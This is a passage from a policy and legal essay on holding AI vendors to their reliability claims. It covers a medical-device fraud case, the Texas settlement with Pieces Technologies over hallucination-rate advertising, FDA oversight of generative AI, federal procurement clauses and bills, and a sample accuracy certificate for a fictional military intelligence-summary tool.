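| Reba Daoust, director of quality assurance and regulatory affairs | One felony count of making false statements | One year of probation, the first six months in home detention, and a $600 fine |

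Prosecutors had agreed to recommend a year and a day in prison for Winslow. Before the sentencing, Johnson wrote in *United States v. Winslow* that significant prison terms would increase the case's effect on the industry. None of the three defendants went to prison.

Johnson, a former FDA enforcement lawyer, treats the prosecutions as an example of the *Park* doctrine. That seems overstated, because *Park* matters most when prosecutors cannot prove what an executive knew. Winslow pleaded guilty to the felony of misbranding with intent to mislead. Intent was still at issue at sentencing, and Judge Saris ordered an extra hearing on whether the pleas were adequate and whether to sentence the executives for fraud.

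The number of people affected by the fault is unclear. Prosecutors estimated in 2024 that "tens of thousands" of patients had received falsely low results, but wrote "thousands" in their 2025 announcement.

The FDA did not catch the fault in its review before sale, even though Magellan discovered it during that review. The agency depended on the company to disclose its own test results. The reporting duties were more useful afterwards, because failing to report was an offence. Prosecutors could compare what Magellan knew in 2013 with what the law required it to report, without showing that each customer had relied on a false statement.

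### Pieces: a severe error in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries

Pieces Technologies, a company in the Dallas area, sold software that used generative AI to summarize hospital patients' conditions and treatment. In August 2023, the company announced that the software had written more than a million summaries, covering over 72,000 patients, in seven months (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It reported a "hallucination rate" of "<.001" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1 per cent. The company said it guaranteed the low rate in its contracts.

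As a proportion, .001 is 0.1 per cent, which would allow up to 1,000 severe errors in a million summaries. Later that year the company was quoting a severe error rate "under 0.001%", or fewer than 10 in a million, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems*.

The public documents do not show why the company's claimed figure improved a hundredfold in a few months. The software may have become that much better, the company may have changed what it counted, or someone may have added a percentage sign to a number that was already a proportion.

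The word "severe" is the other difficulty. In The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces said that it reported its rates using an independently developed system for classifying risk by severity, and that the industry had no common system for hallucinations in hospital summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports a "critical" rate of less than 0.001 per cent and a "severe" rate of less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same limit.

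Grading errors by severity makes sense, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong room number, but it can hide most of the errors. Suppose a model makes 2,000 mistakes in 100,000 summaries and reviewers call one of them severe. The seller can truthfully advertise a severe hallucination rate of 1 per 100,000, but a doctor who hears "hallucination rate" may assume that the other 1,999 mistakes did not happen. The settlement, as quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, defines hallucination much more broadly, as any output that is "incorrect or misleading".

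A rate this low also takes a lot of work to verify. By the formula for a test with no failures, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence. If a clinician took five minutes to check each one against the patient's record, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years for one person working full time. Pieces had written enough summaries for such a check, but its announcement does not give the number checked. Counting only the errors that busy hospital staff noticed and reported would make the rate look lower than it was.

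### The Texas settlement

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an agreement with Pieces. His office's press release (Texas Attorney General, 2024) describes the company's metrics as "likely inaccurate" and alleges that they may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending the company patient data in real time. The press release gives no alternative error rate, and no court tested the allegation.

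WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) summarises what Pieces agreed to do:

- When it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy or how it tests and monitors them.
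- It must tell customers what types of data and models it used in training, what the products are for, and what limits it knows of or reasonably could know of.
- It must disclose misuses that could make errors or harm more likely.

The first of these terms directly addresses the problem of "severe". It doesn't require any particular level of accuracy, so Pieces could keep advertising the same rate if it was true and properly explained.

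The agreement, an "assurance of voluntary compliance", runs for five years and includes no fine. Under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, breaking such an assurance is prima facie evidence of a violation, which means it proves one unless the company rebuts it. The attorney general can reopen the matter, and the agreement generally doesn't affect other people's right to sue. A hospital whose contract guaranteed the rate could therefore still sue for breach, though it would first have to establish what the contract counted as a hallucination.

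Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and told The HIPAA Journal that it had accurately stated its rate. It also objected that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products, although Paxton's announcement implied that it did. The objection is partly fair, because a promise to disclose risks is not an admission that a product is dangerous. But the terms WilmerHale summarises do cover risks to patients, including physical injury from inaccurate output.

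Smarter Technologies bought Pieces a year after the settlement and used its software in a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

### Why Texas used consumer protection law

A state attorney general generally cannot enforce federal device law, because Congress left that to the federal government. Texas relied instead on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which prohibits false, misleading or deceptive selling. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* notes that the company's customers were healthcare facilities, not ordinary consumers. The Act bars businesses with $25 million or more in assets from suing as consumers, so a large hospital would probably have to rely on the attorney general or its contract. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing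 Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes that states can police AI claims without new laws.

It is also doubtful whether software that summarises patients' records is a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted several kinds of health software, including some administrative tools and some "clinical decision support", which helps a clinician decide what to do. Decision support qualifies for the exemption only if it meets four conditions:

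1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the seller does not intend him or her to rely primarily on the software.

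The last condition makes a seller's wording important. According to WilmerHale, the Texas agreement describes Pieces's products as "meant to be relied on by physicians and other medical staff" in treating patients. That description fits poorly with an exemption for software that nobody is supposed to rely on primarily. Pieces could answer that a summary is not a recommendation, or that doctors still had the full record. There is no public sign that the FDA treated the product as a device.

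The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar ban on deception nationally and expects sellers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 it settled with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The commission alleged that the tool was only 53 per cent accurate on general text in independent testing, and that the company had built the underlying model for academic writing.

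Violating this requirement is easier to prove than fraud, because a seller that advertises 98 per cent without any evidence can break it even if the seller believes the number. But consumer protection law mostly applies after a company has made its claim. It does not require the company to give a regulator evidence before the sale, and neither agency would have learned about later malfunctions unless it investigated.

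### How the FDA treats language models in 2026

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI devices, many of which look for abnormalities in medical images. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Hospitals do use language models, but for tasks that sellers say fall outside device law.

Stanford HAI, a research institute, says language models fall in a regulatory grey area. The FDA doesn't regulate websites that only report established medical information, but it does review devices that interpret a patient's data and make risky predictions. A chatbot can report such information and make such predictions in the same answer. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance on decision support and said, among other things, that it would not enforce device rules against some software that gives a clinician a single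 recommendation instead of several options.

In August the FDA announced a discussion paper seeking advice on generative AI devices, covering their risks, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the usual software tests don't suit these products well, because users can ask them almost anything and the answers vary.

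The paper suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. A chatbot that explains a common cold to a patient would score low on both, while software that orders a drug without a doctor's approval would score high. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

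The paper also discusses a "competency-based" approach to evaluation before sale. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

A company that trains an underlying model could also voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about it, which the agency would consult when reviewing a device built on that model. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a maker of gel capsules telling the FDA the ingredients without revealing them to the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's seller would still have to prove the device safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

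This would help when a seller cannot disclose something because its supplier never told it, a problem that also affects fact sheets and military integrators. But a voluntary system may miss the developers with the most to hide, and a developer that earns little from medicine has no strong reason to take part.

None of this is binding yet. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper, which asks 26 questions, is not even draft guidance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says the FDA left open whether the ideas would fit within its existing legal powers. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

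The FDA may also be letting some generative AI devices reach patients first, with their safety to be proven later. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes such a pilot, but only briefly and second-hand, so it is a poor guide to which safeguards apply.

### Planned updates

Clearing every significant change separately would be slow for software that its maker retrains often. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and the risks they could create. It can then make those changes without a new submission.

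Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software every three months on scans from new machines and sell each new version, provided that version finds at least 94 per cent of strokes in a test set kept apart from the training data and does no worse for any age group. Looking for tumours as well would be a new intended use, so the company would have to go back to the FDA.

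The plan ties the accuracy claim to each new version, which an old benchmark score cannot do. The plan works less well when a company builds a device on another developer's language model, because only that developer may know what has changed.

### Known weaknesses of device law

Clearance compares a new device with an older one, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. Small differences can accumulate over several generations without a clinical trial. Johnson & Johnson's all-metal ASR hip implant reached American patients through clearance. The company recalled its ASR implants in 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended replacing the clearance process because it generally does not establish that a device is safe and effective. Congress kept the process,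 and most AI devices have gone through it.

The reporting system depends on people noticing a problem and admitting it. A broken implant is obvious to a surgeon, but a falsely low lead result looks the same as a true one. A wrong sentence in a patient summary can be equally hard to spot, and a doctor who does spot it may correct it without reporting it. Outsiders have also not always been able to find reports easily. In 2019 the FDA released 5.7 million reports that manufacturers had filed over two decades through a programme that kept them out of its main public database.

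The exemptions for software create a different problem, because a seller can often stay outside the rules by describing its product modestly. The developer of Larkspur might call it a "documentation assistant" in the brochure, knowing that doctors will use it to decide on treatment. The exemptions do spare low-risk products from an expensive review, and the FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk software that counts as a device, as Mondaq notes.

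The FDA can consider how a company designs and sells a product, as well as its marketing materials, when deciding the product's intended use. But a maker's knowledge that customers use the product for something else is not enough by itself to change the intended use. This limits what device law can do about general-purpose models. A developer that sells one model for thousands of purposes and makes no medical claims for it may owe few of the duties that Magellan broke, even if many doctors rely on the model's answers.

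## Proposals to make military AI vendors answer for reliability claims

No American law makes a vendor prove to an independent regulator that a language model is reliable before selling it for targeting. Several proposals would do part of what the FDA does for medical tests. A signed accuracy figure in the contract is the simplest and probably the most useful, because the Pentagon could ask for one without waiting for Congress. Most of the broader rules and bills either leave out military purchases or contain little about accuracy.

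### Turning documentation into a promise

The Pentagon could write a developer's model documentation into the contract, which would turn the documentation's factual statements into warranties. This is easy to do, but a system card can run to hundreds of pages, and many of its scores concern tasks that no intelligence analyst performs. The developer would also have a reason to make its next system card vaguer.

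A certification is a narrower proposal, in which a named executive signs a statement that the product does a particular task with a particular error rate, and that a particular test supports the figure. If the statement is false, the signature makes a fraud case easier because it identifies who vouched for the figure, and the company would struggle to argue that the buyer did not care about it. The contract can also make payment depend on the certification, although under *Escobar* calling it a condition of payment does not settle whether the figure was material.

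Federal law already requires sellers on many large contracts to certify their cost data, and the government can cut the price if the data were wrong. Toh and Ayoub want Congress to lower the threshold for this requirement to $750,000 and to narrow the definition of commercial products, which are exempt. Federal law has no equivalent general requirement to certify performance.

A vendor's standard terms are unlikely to make it answer for its reliability claims. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), federal agencies most often buy AI systems as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. The Pentagon could negotiate a certification in a single contract. But a 1996 law restricts new certification rules, so the Pentagon would need either an act of Congress or a written justification approved by the defense secretary to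 require one in its procurement regulations.

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that contracts are a poor substitute for public law. They bind only the parties that sign them, and "other transaction" agreements fall outside the standard law on contract disputes. Contract terms can also change quickly and with little public process. After a public backlash, for example, OpenAI's chief executive used social media to announce amendments to the company's Pentagon deal, within days of the original announcement.

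Much of this argument concerns limits that a vendor places on the government, such as a ban on surveillance. Tillipman notes that a vendor's remedy for a forbidden use usually arrives months or years too late. Delay matters less for a reliability promise, which the vendor makes to the government, because the Pentagon can stop paying. The point about who is bound is harder to answer. If the Pentagon needs the model and decides not to enforce the accuracy figure, the people harmed by the model's errors cannot enforce it, and they may never learn that the figure existed.

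The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* is more hopeful, arguing that procurement lets governments turn legal aims into technical and contract requirements before anyone deploys a system. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's requirements can spread beyond military systems because the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer. Both views are compatible with Tillipman's, since a good contract can get an honest reliability figure from a vendor, but Pentagon leaders in a hurry may not ask for one.

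### What the rules for civilian agencies add

In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies what documents to obtain when they buy a language model. The list includes the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, instructions for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The memo carries out an executive order that allows agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The memo therefore mainly concerns truthfulness and political neutrality, and an agency can comply without learning how often the model gets the agency's own task wrong.

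The memo is also of limited use for targeting software, because the order directed the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate, and that category includes software used to command military forces.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, has gone further, publishing drafts of an AI clause in March and June 2026 and a final version in late September. The March draft would have barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies, but GSA dropped that provision in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

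The final wording on accuracy is weak. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy on factual questions, and must acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete. A vendor that tried hard but produced a mediocre model would probably comply.

The duty to report is more valuable. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a change that materially degrades the model's performance or truthfulness. Suppose an update cuts the fictional Larkspur's accuracy on Persian reports from 98 to 81 per cent. The vendor might lawfully say nothing under an ordinary licence, but its silence would breach this clause. The government can also run its own automated assessments and suspend the model at any time. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*,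 notes that the clause gives the buyer notice of a new model, access to it and a chance to test it.

Vendors get some protection in return. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25 per cent of that order's value. On a $40 million order for Larkspur, the limit would be $10 million. Because the limit applies to removal costs, it should not reduce damages for fraud.

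*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms and requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours. A military command that ordered a model through a GSA contract could get these protections, but the Pentagon's direct agreements with developers do not automatically include them.

### Two bills and the state laws

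The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let people sue AI developers under federal law for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or dangerous defects. Its definition of an express warranty covers any "material, positive statement" about the product, including a sample. The statement need not become part of a bargain, so an entire-agreement clause would not necessarily remove Larkspur's brochure from the case. A developer also could not use its contract with a deployer (whoever uses or operates the system) to limit liability unreasonably.

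The bill's liability provisions contain no exemption for military use. They would create a federal claim, which could weaken the contractor defences in *Boyle* and *Koohi* because those defences block claims under state law. But a court might doubt that Congress meant juries to hear claims from a battlefield. Federal statutes also normally apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, which would be a serious problem for the Minab families. The date of the harm would not be a problem, because the bill covers suits filed after enactment even over earlier harm, according to the National Law Review.

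The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would protect developers from some lawsuits only if they publish a model card and a specification of how the model should behave, and keep both up to date. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, developers could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each redaction.

The protection would apply when licensed professionals use the model in their work. The office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, gives physicians, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers as examples in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). An intelligence analyst does not need a licence of this kind, though the lawyer who advises on a strike does. Congress could write a military version, but the Pentagon would not want vendors to publish weaknesses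 that an enemy could use. Immunity would also remove one of the few ways injured people might get compensation.

State laws on frontier models have limited relevance here. California's, in force since January 2026, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from these models, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. But the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A false claim about a model's ability to read Persian would almost certainly fall outside it. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

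### The Brennan Center's recommendations

Toh and Ayoub's recommendations would mainly help the government check what vendors say. The White House's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security made specific metrics optional in impact assessments, whereas the budget office requires them for other federal uses of AI. Toh and Ayoub would make the metrics mandatory for national security uses too, limit waivers to one year and require unclassified summaries of high-impact systems.

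They would also expand the Pentagon's testing office and have the department negotiate for the data it needs to audit commercial models. Congress would get its own technical staff and could build on Senator Peter Welch's proposed AWARE Act, which calls for annual risk reports. Toh and Mullins go further and want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop and maintain key parts of its AI infrastructure.

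None of these proposals would create a new penalty for false claims, but they would make existing penalties more useful, since the government can't prove that a figure is false if it has no right to test the product. But lawmakers have also considered a defence policy bill that would cut back both cost disclosures and testing requirements, according to Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*.

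| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Does it reach military sales? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed certification | The Pentagon, plus the Justice Department and whistleblowers if the claim is knowingly false | Yes, if the Pentagon asks for it | No department-wide requirement known |
| Budget office memo | The agency buying the model | Exceptions for national security systems | Issued in December 2025 |
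| GSA clause | The contracting officer | Only through GSA contracts | In effect since 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal and state attorneys general, and injured individuals | No stated exemption, but combat claims are uncertain | Introduced in 2025; PolicyRisk lists new cosponsors in March 2026 |
| RISE Act | Courts, by refusing immunity | Barely | In committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* |
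| California's law | The state attorney general | Not for lawful federal activity | In force |
| Brennan Center plan | The White House, the Pentagon and Congress | Yes | Recommendations |

### Which medical duties would work for military AI

A military rule on intended use would make a vendor list the tasks for which it offers a model, and bar its sales staff from promoting the model for other tasks without test results. Listing the tasks is difficult because the Pentagon insists on "all lawful uses", which arguably makes every task an intended one, and may keep the actual task secret from the developer. The AI LEAD Act offers a partial answer for cases where a developer names no intended use. Courts deciding whether a deployer misused the product would infer one from the developer's target market and how it distributed the product. A company that builds a special version for classified networks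 could not plausibly claim to have sold a general writing assistant.

Of the proposed duties, the requirement to provide evidence before sale is weakened most when the buyer is a state. The FDA protects patients from sellers and has no need for the product. The Pentagon would be judging a tool that its own commanders want, sometimes in the middle of a war, and it can waive many of its own rules. The closest military equivalent of FDA review would let the Pentagon's independent testing director decide whether a model may be used for a targeting task. The defense secretary could overrule the director for a limited period, after telling Congress why. This would still be weaker than FDA review, because the director and the commanders work for the same department.

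Labelling a tool's limits transfers best to military use. An operator's screen could show that a tool has passed a test on English and Persian reports but not on Korean ones. In many cases the label would have to be secret, since an enemy who knew that a model misread handwritten reports might start writing by hand. A secret label would still serve most of its purpose, because the operator needs the warning more than the public does. An integrator would need to show the developer's warnings on the operator's screen, which a contract can require.

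Incident reporting needs a larger change. A medical device maker hears about faults from doctors and patients, but Anthropic, for example, could not read the Pentagon's prompts. Commands would have to report errors to a central office and to cleared staff at the vendor, and vendors would have to report faults they find elsewhere. Even then, many of the worst errors would go unreported, because the people in a wrongly struck building are not customers, may be in enemy territory, and cannot know which software was involved. The central office should therefore accept reports from aid groups and journalists and compare them with the strike records.

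Under change control, the vendor and the Pentagon could agree in advance which updates the vendor may make and which test each new version must pass, as is done with medical devices. This could fit the 30-day deployment target if the test is ready before the model. But the method assumes that performance changes mainly when the product does. That assumption is safer for a blood lead test than for a targeting model, because enemies who learn how analysts use the model can plant false reports or change their own code words. A military approval should therefore expire after a fixed time even if the software has not changed, and testers would have to keep adding new deceptions to the test.

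Criminal liability for executives is the hardest duty to copy. The *Park* rule, which can convict an executive who did not know about a violation, makes sense for a dirty warehouse that the executive had the power to clean. It is a poor fit for language models because they are certain to make some errors, and the executive may have no access to the classified network where those errors happen. A better precedent is the 2002 law that requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with up to ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a false one. The military equivalent would punish executives for lying about test results rather than for the model's failures on the battlefield.

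### A certification for an intelligence-summary tool

The invented certificate below is for Larkspur. The developer's chief executive would sign it, and the contract would make it a condition of payment.

1. **Task.** Larkspur version 4.2 summarises one intelligence report in no more than 200 words. A summary counts as wrong if it gives a wrong date, place, name or quantity, leaves out one that the reader needs, or includes anything the report does not support. A refusal also counts as wrong.
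2. **Conditions.** These figures apply to typed reports of up to five pages in English or Persian, using the standing instructions attached. We have not tested Larkspur on handwriting, other languages or text written to manipulate it.
3. **Error rate.** Larkspur gets no more than 2 in 100 English summaries wrong, and no more than 5 in 100 Persian ones.
4. **Test size.** Government testers chose 1,000 reports in each language at random from the command's files for the past year. We had never seen them. Two analysts checked every summary and found 12 wrong in English and 38 wrong in Persian.
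5. **Expiry.** This certificate ends after six months. It ends sooner if anyone changes the model or its instructions, or if the command starts using it in a new theatre.
6. **Duty to report.** We will tell the contracting officer within seven days if we learn of anything suggesting that the true error rate is higher than we have stated. The command will send our cleared staff the errors it finds.
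7. **Signature.** I have asked the people who test Larkspur whether they know of any result that contradicts this certificate. They have told me of none.

The promised limits are higher than the measured rates of 1.2 and 3.8 per cent because a model's error rate in a test can be low by chance. Twelve errors in 1,000 support a limit of 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and 38 support a limit of 5 per cent. If each analyst needs 20 minutes per summary, the checking takes about 1,333 hours, or just under three weeks for twelve analysts working 40-hour weeks.

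The signature paragraph covers companies whose engineers know the real figure but whose bid writers do not. If the executive never asked, the certificate is false on that point alone. If the executive asked and the engineers hid a bad result, the executive is probably innocent, but investigators know whom to question next.

A certificate like this would not have saved the school in Minab, because a faithful summary of an outdated report counts as correct. It also does not cover the risk of error across several summaries. If errors are independent and occur at the certified limit, an officer who reads ten English summaries has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one with an error.

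### Objections and replies

Vendors may refuse to sell on these terms. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw its draft clause. Will reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thinks the final version could still "hamper" technology companies' participation in the public market. The contractors' association PSC (2026) had asked for a phased introduction and lighter compliance burdens. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at AI companies. The respondents found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and preferred flexible, negotiated agreements to fixed requirements.

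That research suggests the design of the duty matters more than whether there is one. A vendor that honestly misses its reliability figure could have to refund part of its fee, with triple damages only for a vendor that knew the figure was false or was reckless about it. Companies should find that easier to accept than open-ended liability for a strike. The Pentagon also has more suppliers to choose from, and so more bargaining power, than when it depended on Anthropic. Some small companies might still leave because they can't afford the testing, which is a good reason for the government to pay for it.

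Vendors may also stay in the military market but disclose less. Fraud law punishes false statements more readily than silence, so cautious lawyers will tell sales staff to promise nothing. The Pentagon can counter this by refusing to use a model for a targeting task until the vendor certifies a reliability figure for that task. It should also promise to count disclosed weaknesses in a vendor's favour, an idea it could borrow from the RISE Act without granting immunity. Vendors will find that promise harder to believe because of the supply chain dispute with Anthropic.

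Vendors can also say, as Palantir has, that the military controls how their products are used. This is a strong objection to making Larkspur's developer pay for a bombed building, but a much weaker one to the certificate, which covers one version doing one task under stated conditions and lapses when the command changes them. Vendors also have a good deal of control. Toh and Mullins observe that the military largely rents its AI, which limits its ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions.

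The most serious objection is that delay also leads to deaths. Suppose a command produces 1,000 summaries a day with a tool that gets 4 per cent wrong. A new tool has a nine in ten chance of getting only 2 per cent wrong and a one in ten chance of getting 6 per cent wrong. If the new tool is better, each day of testing leads to 20 avoidable errors, which averages 18 a day given the nine in ten chance. If the new tool is worse and the command adopts it without a test, it would take 180 days to notice, and by then the tool would have caused 3,600 extra errors. Given the one in ten chance, that averages 360.

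On these figures, a test that reliably catches the bad tool is worth running if it takes less than 20 days. The three-week check of Larkspur is about at that limit, but a three-month test would do more harm than good. In an emergency, a command could use the new tool alongside the old one while testing continued, with a warning on the screen. The 20-day limit depends heavily on the one-in-ten guess, which the Pentagon could replace with its own record of how often new versions have turned out worse.
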